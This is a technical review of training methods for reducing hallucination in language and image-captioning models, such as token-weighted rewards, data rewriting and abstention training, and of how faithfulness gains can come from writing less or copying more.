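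The same evaluator labelled the training answers and measured faithfulness, so the models may partly have learned to make errors that it misses. Some of the other evidence does not depend on this evaluator. On ConFiQA, where a program scores answers by matching them against the expected ones, Qwen3-8B reached an accuracy of 80.2 after BALTO, compared with 70.6 before training and 74.4 with the better version of GRPO.

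A separate model, DeepSeek-V3.2, also compared pairs of answers on the other two benchmarks. It preferred the answers from GRPO and FSPO to BALTO's in fewer than half of the comparisons, except on FinLLM-Eval with Qwen3-4B, where it chose GRPO with the share of claims 57.7% of the time. It could declare a tie, which counted as no win for the other method, so a figure just below 50% doesn't show that it preferred BALTO.

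### Why the positive advantages matter

Li and colleagues changed one part of BALTO at a time and retrained Qwen3-8B. These are the results on FinLLM-Eval, where the combined score is faithfulness multiplied by informativeness:

| Version | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| No positive advantages | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Half the usual positive advantage | 87.5 | 43.4 | 38.0 |
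| Double the usual positive advantage | 90.2 | 54.1 | 48.8 |
| Fixed advantage of +0.3 | 40.6 | 62.4 | 25.3 |
| Fixed advantage of +1 | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |
| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |

Removing the positive advantages reduced the number of claims, as expected, but also made the answers less faithful. This may be because a penalty alone can just move the model to another wrong token, while raising the probability of supported facts gives it some guidance about what to write instead.

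Fixed positive advantages instead raised informativeness to 77.4 and lowered faithfulness to 49.6. On RAGTruth, informativeness rose from 71.1 to 89.8 and faithfulness fell from 98.4 to 72.2. In the example with 4 wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, a fixed +1 gives a total reward of 40 against a penalty of 4, so making more claims raises the net reward even if some are false.

The size of the reward did not affect faithfulness consistently. Faithfulness was lower with a fixed +0.3 than with +1 on both benchmarks, although the larger reward should encourage more false claims. On ConFiQA it was higher with +0.3, at 84.0 compared with 76.3 for +1. The tables give one figure for each version, so random variation between training runs may explain some of these differences.

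Penalising the whole false claim lowered both scores. Penalising all of "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", for example, would also lower the probability of "revenue" and "2024", which the model needs to state the correct figure.

### Which labelling errors do more harm

Li and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by corrupting some of them. In one run, they removed the labels from 20% of the hallucinated tokens, so these tokens were not penalized. The combined score on FinLLM-Eval fell by 9%, from 53.6 to 48.7. In another run, they labelled 20% of the supported tokens as hallucinated, and the score fell by 38%, from 53.6 to 33.2.

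They conclude that mislabelling supported tokens does more damage, but the second run also had many more wrong labels. With 4 wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, mislabelling 20% produces an average of 0.8 wrong labels in the first run and 8 in the second. Ten times as many mistakes lowered the score about four times as much, so at that ratio one missed hallucination would do more harm than one false alarm.

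The evaluator's false alarms are probably much rarer than those in the second run. When people checked it on 90 answers, it caught 92.4% of the hallucinated claims, and 81.3% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated. For the detector that Goyal and Durrett used on XSum, 62.0% of flagged words were hallucinated. At the evaluator's rates, it would raise about 21 false alarms for every 100 hallucinated claims. If claims are of similar length, it would wrongly flag less than one of the 40 supported tokens in the example, or about 2%.

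### Is the balance better than before training?

Li and colleagues argue that BALTO improves the trade-off between faithfulness and informativeness. Their combined scores support this in comparison with the other training methods, but not always in comparison with the untrained model:

| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO, share of claims | FSPO | BALTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | ConFiQA | 68.2 | 90.0 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
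| Qwen3-8B | RAGTruth | 40.4 | 67.9 | 62.1 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | FinLLM-Eval | 34.6 | 46.9 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | ConFiQA | 80.3 | 81.7 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | RAGTruth | 62.2 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | FinLLM-Eval | 57.1 | 34.1 | 33.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RAGTruth | 39.6 | 48.9 | 63.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | FinLLM-Eval | 41.9 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 48.4 |

For Qwen3-4B, the untrained model has the highest combined score on both RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. BALTO raised the model's faithfulness on FinLLM-Eval from 57.1 to 88.7, but after training only 42.1% of its answers made as many claims as before.

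That percentage is a poor measure of lost information, because the appendix to *BALTO* defines it by the number of claims, whether or not the source supports them. Suppose the untrained model's summary makes six claims about Mr Hale's rescue, one of which is an invented age. If the trained model makes only the other five, its summary counts as uninformative, although it has lost nothing the article supports. If the trained model replaces the age with a trivial but true remark, its summary counts as informative.

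The comparison also favours the untrained model because its informativeness is assumed to be 100% in the combined score. If it answered the same questions again, some of the new answers would make fewer claims than the first ones. For example, if the two answers made the same number of claims for 10% of the questions, the new answer would make fewer for about 45%, and informativeness would be only 55%. To stay ahead of BALTO on the combined score, the untrained Qwen3-4B would need an informativeness of at least 86% on RAGTruth and 66% on FinLLM-Eval. Li and colleagues do not report its informativeness on a second set of answers.

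Chance alone should not lower the score below about 50%, because two answers from the same model are equally likely to contain more claims. BALTO's 42.1% therefore suggests that Qwen3-4B made fewer claims on FinLLM-Eval after training. The score was only 23.3% with all-or-nothing GRPO. Neither figure measures how many of the missing claims were supported.

A fourth benchmark, MT-RAG, gives some evidence that BALTO keeps relevant content. It compares the words in a model's answers with those in reference answers. The model's answers covered 44.7% of the reference words before training, 47.4% after BALTO, and 44.4% after GRPO with the share of claims. Overlap in wording is a rough measure, but unlike the number of claims, it does not reward a model for adding irrelevant claims.

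### A separate reward for information

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, explicitly reward informativeness. In their method, RLFH, the model being trained splits its own answer into single statements, compares each with passages from Wikipedia and rates its usefulness from 1 to 5. The reward for truth goes to the last token of the statement, and the training algorithm, PPO, spreads some of the credit to earlier tokens. Each sentence also earns a reward for the useful statements it contains, with each additional statement adding less.

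With the settings for Qwen2.5-7B, a statement with the top usefulness rating receives a reward of about 0.56 if it is correct and a penalty of about 2.13 if it is wrong. Based on these values alone, the model should include the statement only if it is at least 79% likely to be correct. But a sentence with one such statement also receives about 0.97 for informativeness, whether or not the statement is true. That lowers the threshold to about 43%, so a model that maximised the total reward would include some statements that are more likely false than true.

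In the experiments, the model still became more cautious. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote biographies, the average number of incorrect facts fell from 23.1 to 15.5, but correct facts also fell from 20.9 to 17.5, and the share of requests it answered fell from 73% to 59%. Llama 3.1 8B did better on HotpotQA questions, where correct facts rose from 4.6 to 6.2 and incorrect ones fell from 2.4 to 2.1.

Wen and colleagues also varied where they placed the reward. The average share of correct facts for Qwen2.5-7B was 63.8% before training, 65.1% with one reward per answer, 65.5% with one per sentence and 66.8% with one per statement. The order was the same for Llama. This supports assigning rewards to smaller units, though these experiments also measure factuality instead of faithfulness.

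### Weights without labels

*DEEPO* (Zhuang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains models that reason about images and videos. It keeps one score per answer, without trying to identify the wrong tokens, and adjusts each token's advantage according to how certain the model was at that position. Certainty matters because, as with gradient ascent, an ordinary penalty hardly affects an error that the model is almost sure to make.

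Their measure of uncertainty is τ = 1 − Σp(v)², summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is near 0 when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and near 1 when it spreads its probability over many. They multiply each token's advantage by τ in answers with a positive advantage and by 1/(τ + 0.05) in answers with a negative one, after dividing these multipliers by their average over the batch.

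Before that last step, a token with a probability of 0.99 in a failed answer gets a multiplier of about 14, while one of 50 equally likely tokens gets about 1. The push on the high-probability token rises from 0.01 to about 0.14, well below the 0.95 for the low-probability one. Many high-probability tokens in a wrong answer are ordinary words such as "the", and DEEPO strengthens the penalty on them too. When Zhuang and colleagues marked the hallucinated parts of failed answers, they found that the weights there were 1.75 to 1.80 times as large as elsewhere, but the pushes were only 1.15 to 1.25 times as large.

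DEEPO has a second part, which helps with questions where every sampled answer might fail. It gives the model the beginning of a worked solution and lets it continue, so that at least one answer may succeed and the advantages are no longer all zero. The table shows accuracy on three hallucination benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs:

| Training | POPE | VideoHallucer | HallusionBench |
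|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.7 | 52.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO with token weights | 84.4 | 54.2 | 68.7 |
| GRPO with worked beginnings | 84.7 | 55.2 | 68.2 |
| Both (DEEPO) | 85.8 | 57.6 | 69.7 |

VideoHallucer was the only benchmark on which the token weights alone improved results by more than the typical variation between GRPO runs. These benchmarks test answers to specific questions, so they don't show whether the weights would make a longer description less detailed.

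## Weighting compared with removing, rewriting or labelling the training text

Once a detector has flagged "71-year-old" in the reference about Mr Hale, a developer doesn't have to change the token weights. There are several other ways to handle the example:

| Method | What the model learns from | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the example | Nothing in it | Loses "river", "canoe" and all the other supported text |
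| Rewrite the clause | "Firefighters have rescued a man from a river in Durham…" | Needs a writer, who may add new errors |
| Add a control token | The whole reference, after a marker that says it contains unsupported text | Only works if other examples carry the opposite marker |
| Teach abstention | A statement that the article does not give the age | The model may also abstain when it could answer |
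| Weight the tokens | The whole reference, with little or no loss on "71-year-old" | Shows the model no alternative |

Dropping faulty examples is simple but wastes data. If the XSum training set resembles the test references that Maynez and colleagues checked, dropping every faulty example would leave less than a quarter of it. Abstention suits question answering better than summarization, because few readers want a summary to list what the article leaves out.

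### What a rewritten reference adds

Rewriting the clause produces a reference in which "man" comes directly after "rescued a", which masking can't do. It also removes the age from the context, so later words can't depend on it.

The canoeing example from the discussion of token weights shows how much this matters. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the references that add an unsupported detail. The table gives the probability of adding a detail at which the loss is lowest:

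| References that add a detail | Ordinary training | Drop or mask | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

In the 60% row, the detector misses 12 of every 100 references. Masking leaves those 12 and the 40 that were clean from the start, so the missed references make up 12/52, or 0.23, of what remains. Rewriting also adds 48 clean examples, which lowers the share to 12/100, or 0.12. Its advantage over masking is small when most references are already clean and very large when few are.

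However, the rewritten text has to read naturally, which may be why Zhou and colleagues got worse results from deleting flagged words than from masking them. Flores and Cohan deleted whole sentences, which keeps the text grammatical. Neither experiment compared masking with a fluent rewrite of the same clauses.

In Cha and Lee's dialogue experiments, ordinary training on the rewritten replies in FaithDial gave a higher Q² score (0.844) than their best weighting did on the original Wizard of Wikipedia (0.804). But with ordinary training on both datasets, SummaC was lower on FaithDial (0.176) than on Wizard of Wikipedia (0.294). The two datasets also have different test examples, so we can't tell from these results whether rewriting works better than weighting.

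### Marking the example with a control token

A control token indicates what kind of text comes next. Rashkin and colleagues (2021) trained a dialogue model with control tokens indicating whether the source passage supports the reply, whether the reply is in the first person, and how closely its wording follows the passage. When the model is in use, it always receives the tokens for a supported reply that avoids the first person and closely follows the passage's wording.

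The model still learns grammar and phrasing from faulty replies, but it learns to associate their faults with a marker that the program will never use. The weakness is that one marker covers the whole reply, so in the running example "canoe" would get the same marker as "71". If every reference in a collection added an age, none would have the "supported" marker, and the model would have no more evidence of how to leave the age out than it gets from masking.

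Cha and Lee compared control tokens with loss weights, although their weights apply to whole examples. On Wizard of Wikipedia, control tokens raised Q² from 0.695 to 0.717, far less than the entropy weights did. On FaithDial they made almost no difference (0.841 against 0.844), perhaps because nearly every reply there is supported, so there is little for the tokens to distinguish. On the medical summaries in MediQA, Q² fell from 0.833 to 0.819. Cha and Lee used default settings and one small model, so control tokens might do better with more tuning.

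### When there is no source

All of these methods are harder to apply when a model answers questions from memory. Suppose a training example pairs the question "How old is Martin Hale?" with the answer "71". There is no article to check the answer against, and it may well be true. But if the model hasn't already learned Hale's age, training on the example may teach it to state the ages of people it has learned nothing about. The same answer is harmless for a model that learned his age during pretraining. A developer therefore has to test each model to find out which answers are unsupported.

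In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to test whether new facts in fine-tuning cause hallucination, as several researchers had suspected. They used Google's PaLM 2-S model and short questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database. Before fine-tuning, the model answered each question 170 times, with varied prompts and some random sampling. They classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the correct answer, and about 36% of the facts were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

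The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had memorised everything, and the unknown facts did clear damage. Test accuracy, in percentage points, roughly followed a straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

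K and U are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model had learned, each divided by the size of the training set. When the model was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on the questions it had originally answered most reliably was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model trained on unfamiliar examples can't easily learn the right answer to each question, but it can lower its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. They call this an intelligent "blind guess".

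To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new questions, as the topic became less familiar, the model came closer to choosing B and C half the time each. This resembles the frequency calculation for invented ages, except that here the repeated context is the model's lack of knowledge about the topic.

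### Teaching the model to say it doesn't know

If a model copies the answers attached to unfamiliar questions, a developer can change those answers to "I don't know". Kang and colleagues did this with trivia questions, and their model said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. The labels have to match what the model knows, because when they used the same number of labels but did not reserve them for unfamiliar questions, the model abstained about equally often on both kinds.

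Gekhman and colleagues relabelled the unknown half of a training set in the same way. The model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% for a model that answered everything. Correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions and wrong ones from 57% to about 22%, so the model lost about one correct answer for every five wrong ones it avoided. Relabelling also prevented the damage from long training. Accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8% after 50 passes.

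Deciding which questions to relabel is hard near the boundary of a model's knowledge. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) argues that sorting questions by how often the model answers correctly produces many wrong labels near that boundary, which leads the model to abstain or hallucinate too often. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention methods, notes contradictory findings on whether the habit of abstaining carries over to other subjects and models.

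### Keeping only familiar examples

*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents NOVA, which drops training examples instead of relabelling them. Before fine-tuning, the model answers each training instruction several times. An example scores well if the answers are consistent with each other and many of them mean the same as the reference answer. A separate model rates the example's quality, and NOVA keeps the examples with the best combined rank.

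Si and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the 5% of Alpaca-GPT4 that NOVA ranked highest. Alpaca-GPT4 contains about 52,000 instructions with answers by GPT-4. They then measured FActScore, the share of claims in the model's biographies that Wikipedia supports. It was 50.5% with the NOVA subset and 41.9% with the full dataset. The biographies also contained slightly more facts with the subset, 33.8 on average compared with 32.0, so the model did not improve by writing less.

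Much of the gain may come from using less data. Three other filters that also kept 5% of the examples, but did not look for familiar ones, scored between 46.7% and 47.2%. Selecting by familiarity alone gave the highest score, 55.6%, but lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions, from 64.6 to 48.6. Gekhman and colleagues also found that selecting too strictly can reduce accuracy. A model trained only on facts it already knew perfectly got 40.5% of test questions right, compared with 43.6% for one trained on facts it knew less reliably.

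### Rewriting answers to match what the model knows

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared several ways of changing the training answers, using 3,468 questions and instructions from volunteers:

- FLAME replaces answers that need factual knowledge with the untuned model's own answers.
- UNIT-cut deletes claims to which the untuned model gives a low probability.
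- Evidence Rewrite starts from the untuned model's own answer, checks it against Wikipedia and has another model write a new answer from the supported claims.
- Recall Rewrite starts from the original answer and removes the claims that the untuned model can't recall.

To decide what the model can recall, Recall Rewrite turns each factual claim into five questions and has the untuned model answer each one twice. It keeps the claim if at least two questions get a confirming answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5-mini then rewrites each training answer without the rejected claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. For Qwen 3 4B, this removed about 21% of the factual claims and turned 302 training answers into refusals. The remaining training answers averaged 16.5 claims, compared with 18.5 in the original data.

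Becker and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on WildHalu, which has questions on 500 varied subjects, and on 500 requests for biographies. These results are for Qwen 3 4B. A claim counts as supported if web pages or Wikipedia confirm it, so this tests factuality.

| Training | WildHalu refusals | WildHalu supported claims | WildHalu share supported | Biography refusals | Biography supported claims | Biography share supported |
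|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims but also lost the most information. On biographies, judging from the percentages, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000 and supported claims fell by half. The model refused half of the requests, and the biographies it did write had about 18 claims each instead of 28. The improvement looks larger in FActScore, which rose from 34.1 to 76.4, because Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported.

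UNIT-cut is better for keeping information. It removed about 2,900 unsupported claims from the biographies and lost almost no supported ones. When Becker and colleagues limited Recall Rewrite's training data to 100 refusals, its share of supported claims on biographies dropped to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's, and it made only 2,989 supported claims. Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage on biographies therefore came from learning to refuse.

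The results for OLMo 3 7B were similar but less extreme. Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu and from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies. On biographies, however, the number of supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730, and refusals rose from 3 to 120.

Another experiment tested whether unknown claims were the cause. Becker and colleagues kept the questions and the number of refusals the same and varied the share of known claims among the factual claims in the other answers. The share of supported claims in Qwen's biographies was 51.8% when all of these claims were known, 39.5% when half were, and 39.1% when none were. Almost all of the benefit came from removing the second half of the unknown claims. Qwen's refusals fell from 214 to 13 and then 4 as the share of known claims dropped. The account by Kang and colleagues suggests that this is because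 the model learns how to respond to unfamiliar questions mainly from refusals when no unknown claims remain, but also from confident answers when some do.

Becker and colleagues did not test masking the unknown claims, so their results show that changing the text can work, but not that it works better than giving the same claims a weight of zero.

### A token for rejected answers

Weights can also depend on the model's knowledge. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers to each question, uses them to score the model's knowledge of the subject, and scales the learning signal for the whole example by that score. It also encourages the model to say "I don't know".

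SEAL works on single tokens. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, add a special rejection token to the vocabulary. At each position, they split the loss between the reference token y and the rejection token:

−(1 − α) log p(y) − α log p(reject)

α = 0.5 × (1 − p(y) / highest probability of any token)

If the model gives "71" a probability of 0.02 and "man" 0.95, α is about 0.49. The reference token then has a weight of 0.51, and the rejection token has the remaining 0.49. SEAL is therefore a form of token weighting that supplies an alternative, though the alternative signals doubt instead of giving a supported word. An extra term discourages rejection when the model's top prediction is correct.

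The formula fails in the same case as Error Norm Truncation. When many ages are equally probable, α is zero and "71" keeps its full weight in the loss.

When generating an answer, SEAL never outputs the rejection token. It considers eight candidate answers at a time and lowers the scores of those where rejection was likely. Huang and colleagues compared SEAL with ordinary training and with a filter that kept only examples about subjects with popular Wikipedia pages. The other methods chose the most probable token at each step, so the fairest comparison is with a version of SEAL that did the same. The table gives FActScore for biographies and an F1 score for LongFact, a test of long factual answers.

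| Model and test | Ordinary | Filtering | SEAL, training only | SEAL, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 24.95 | 28.24 | 27.40 | 29.75 |
| Llama 3 8B, LongFact | 64.52 | 63.08 | 65.43 | 67.21 |
| Mistral 7B, biographies | 18.13 | 19.37 | 20.10 | 21.68 |
| Mistral 7B, LongFact | 53.57 | 56.26 | 55.16 | 58.30 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, biographies | 28.08 | 28.19 | 28.21 | 29.24 |
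| Mistral Nemo 12B, LongFact | 59.53 | 62.01 | 62.31 | 64.79 |

The training objective alone beat ordinary training in every row, but it was about as good as filtering, ahead in four rows and behind in two. The full method did best in every row, so the search for better answers accounts for much of SEAL's lead. With Llama, the full method also raised the average number of correct claims in a biography from 13.9 with ordinary training to 17.7, which shows that its lead did not come from saying less. Before any fine-tuning, however, the same model averaged 29.3 correct claims and had a FActScore of 33.05, so SEAL recovered only part of what the model had lost through fine-tuning on these examples.

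## How to tell whether faithfulness was bought with information

The SEAL experiments counted correct claims, but few other experiments with token weights have done so. Without such a count, a better faithfulness score may only mean that the model copies more, writes less or avoids the kinds of detail it tends to get wrong.

Suppose an article contains 16 facts worth reporting. Model A's summary makes 10 claims, 2 of them wrong, and model B's makes 5, all correct. If each correct claim conveys one of the 16 facts, the scores are:

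| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of claims that are correct) | 80% | 100% |
| Supported facts delivered | 8 | 5 |
| Recall (share of the 16 facts delivered) | 50% | 31% |

B has higher precision and A has higher recall. Which summary is better depends on how much harm an error does. If one wrong claim cancels the value of k correct ones, A is worth 8 − 2k and B is worth 5, so B is better only if k is above 1.5. The model that wrote B may not have learned anything about faithfulness. If A's two errors come in its second half, cutting A off after five claims gives the same scores as B without any training.

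*Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* reports an extreme case. The researchers trained InstructBLIP, an image-description model, with two rewards. One was precision alone (1 minus object-level CHAIR), and the other was an F1 score that combines precision and recall.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Caption-level CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
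| None (original model) | 72.9 | 71.3 | 60.9 |
| Precision only | 93.7 | 20.6 | 14.4 |
| Precision and recall | 93.2 | 70.2 | 17.8 |

The precision-only model has the best CHAIR score of the three, but its captions cover only about a fifth of the objects in the pictures.

### Faithfulness at the same level of copying

Copying is harder to spot than short output, because a summary made of copied phrases can still be long and informative. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) controlled for it. They measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that also appear in the source. They sorted the training examples into four groups by the coverage of their references and fine-tuned a separate BART model on each group. They also trained a baseline model on all the examples. None of the four models used a method for reducing errors, so together they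 show how faithfulness changes with copying alone.

They used Gigaword headlines and WikiHow, which pairs how-to paragraphs with one-sentence summaries. They avoided XSum because so many of its references contain hallucinations, and CNN/DailyMail because its references copy so much from the articles. Three crowd workers judged each of 200 summaries per model, and the faithfulness score is the percentage of judgements in which a worker found that the article supported the summary. On Gigaword, the score rose from 71.8 for the control model that copied least (coverage 50.3) to 89.2 for the one that copied most (coverage 86.9).

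Ladhak and colleagues compared loss truncation and Goyal and Durrett's detector-based masking with these controls. In the table, the last column estimates the faithfulness of a control with the same coverage, using a straight line between the two nearest control models. (The paper's table of WikiHow controls seems to have its two columns swapped, so the estimates use the order that agrees with its other tables.)

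| Dataset and training | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control at same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword, baseline | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Gigaword, loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Gigaword, masking | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| WikiHow, baseline | 82.8 | 86.9 | 88.2 |
| WikiHow, loss truncation | 84.9 | 87.8 | 88.7 |
| WikiHow, masking | 84.2 | 88.8 | 88.5 |

Both methods copied more than the baseline and were more faithful. Loss truncation scored below the control on both datasets, while masking scored below it on Gigaword and slightly above it on WikiHow. These gaps are all about a point or less, and the standard error of each score, based on 600 judgements, is at least about 1.3 points. The methods were therefore neither measurably better nor clearly worse than the controls.

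Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the improvements come mainly from copying. The Gigaword figures fit the narrower claim that loss truncation improved faithfulness, but no more than fine-tuning on a quarter of the data, chosen only by how much the references copy. Between the coverage of the baseline and that of loss truncation, the control's faithfulness rises by only about 0.6 points, while loss truncation gained 3.8. Most of that gain closed the baseline's gap with the controls, which were well ahead of it at a similar level of copying.

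Their own remedy selects among finished summaries instead of changing the training loss. All four control models summarise the article, a classifier fine-tuned on the human judgements scores each summary, and the program picks the one with the least copying among those that pass a threshold. On Gigaword, this lowered coverage to 64.6 and gave a faithfulness of 84.2, about 2.5 points above the control. On WikiHow, faithfulness was about one point above the control. When human judgements replaced the classifier, faithfulness on Gigaword reached 98.0 at a coverage of 63.6. This is an upper limit, because the same judgements were used to choose and score the summaries, but it suggests that at least one of the four summaries is usually both faithful and reworded.

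Coverage, a control for copying, does not measure lost content. One WikiHow article explains that people with inflammatory bowel disease need fluids because diarrhoea causes dehydration. The baseline summary was "Drink plenty of water to stay hydrated", and with loss truncation it became "Drink plenty of water". The shorter version is faithful but leaves out the reason for drinking it.

### Captions of matched length

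Limiting every model to the same number of tokens is a simple way to control for length. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) does this for a method that does not use token weights. A model like LLaVA-1.5-7b has 1,024 attention heads, small components that determine which parts of the input affect the next token. The method selects 32 heads linked to hallucination and trains a small add-on that changes only those heads. During generation, a second mechanism makes object words less likely whenever these heads put little attention on the image.

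On 400 pictures, caption-level CHAIR fell from 0.370 to 0.230. But the average caption shrank from 61.1 words to 29.6, and object recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. The add-on had learned to prefer COCO's human-written captions, which are short, so the training examples caused some of the shortening.

When captions were limited to 64 tokens, CHAIR still fell from 0.280 to 0.215, so the original model's freedom to write past that limit can't explain the whole improvement. Shorter captions could still have contributed, because the new captions averaged 27.9 words and the original model's 49.5. If the original model's errors were spread evenly over its words, stopping it at 27.9 words would leave about 17% of its captions with an error, compared with 21.5% for the method.

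That estimate may be unfair to the method, since a short caption can mention more objects per word. Object-level CHAIR, which accounts for this, fell only from 0.107 to 0.091, and the lower figure is within the 95% interval for the original model. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully match length, and they describe their method as more conservative, not as a general improvement in captions.

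### Captions of matched recall

Comparing captions of equal length can still miss a loss of information, because a model can name fewer objects without writing shorter captions. *HallE-Control* (2023) warned against comparing hallucination rates when captions differ greatly in length and in the number of objects they name. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) examined four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7b trained with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. All four named fewer objects than the original model, but one of them, RLAIF-V, wrote longer captions.

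Lee's control is the original model with a constant added to the logit of its stop token. A larger constant makes the model stop earlier, and Lee chose the value that gave the same object recall as the trained model. The last two columns below show how much of the drop in object-level CHAIR could be reproduced by early stopping, first at the same caption length and then at the same recall.

| Model | Object-level CHAIR | Recall | Words | Reproduced at same length | Reproduced at same recall |
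|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4 | 80.5 | 89.7 | – | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 93.4 | 0% | 61% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 77.6 | 14% | 77% |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 75.1 | 22% | 86% |

When the original model stopped early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall, its CHAIR was about 7.7. RLAIF-V's real advantage is therefore 4.3 points instead of 11. On another 500 pictures, early stopping reproduced 58% to 74% of the gains of three of the four models. The fourth model, HA-DPO, had a gain too small to give a reliable percentage.

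The result depends on how much recall a model gives up. On AMBER, a different image set, RLAIF-V lost only 1.8 points of coverage, and stopping reproduced only 20% of its gain. A similar control would also suit the stop-token objective of Yue and colleagues, which lowered both CHAIR and recall.

Object-level CHAIR also counts every mention of an object, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by repeatedly mentioning something that is in the image. In Lee's captions, 57% to 65% of object mentions repeated something the caption had already named. When Lee counted each object once per caption and combined precision with recall, none of the four models improved significantly on the original.

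Lowering the stop-token logit made three of the trained models write more, but this recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall, and 94% to 96% of the added mentions were repeats. Training had changed what the models wrote about as well as when they stopped.

### Does more detail have to bring more errors?

In *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue that the evidence linking detail to hallucination is partly a fault of measurement. The link matters here because if every extra detail carried the same unavoidable risk of error, a method that reduces hallucination would have to reduce detail too. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO pictures and manually checked the hallucinations that CHAIR reported. More than 55% of these were not real errors. CHAIR counted an "orange" in "orange juice" and a "bowl" in "toilet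 bowl", and it penalised correct details that the annotators had left out. Detailed captions contain more phrases like these, so CHAIR exaggerates their error rate the most.

This weakens the evidence but doesn't overturn it, since nearly half of the reported hallucinations may have been real. Feng and colleagues did not recalculate how the error rate changes with length after removing the false alarms.

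Feng and colleagues also tried to generate detailed captions without adding errors. Their method generates several short facts about a picture in parallel, so that earlier sentences can't cause errors in later ones, and then has the model combine them. They scored the results with measures of precision and recall based on CLIP, a model that compares images with text. For LLaVA-1.5, recall rose from 25.47 to 25.79 and precision from 28.31 to 28.40. For MiniGPT-4, recall rose from 25.34 to 26.16, but precision fell from 25.84 to 25.69. Such small differences, on measures they designed themselves, don't establish whether the method adds detail without adding errors.

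In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) later studied why errors become more common as a text goes on. In one test, they cropped pictures to about a third of their area. In another, they put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes left the model with less to describe, and hallucinations appeared earlier in its answers. The number of words already written can't explain that. Yue and colleagues' explanation, that the model keeps going after it runs out of things it can recognise, fits better.

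Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, reached a similar conclusion about text. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and checked each claim against Wikipedia and Google Search. The share of correct claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. Early mistakes had little effect on later claims. When the researchers put a false statement into the first sentence, the rest of the biography was 91.2% correct, compared with 90.8% without it. Accuracy fell more when the model wrote at length about one topic than when it covered several, which suggests that it was running out of facts it knew well.

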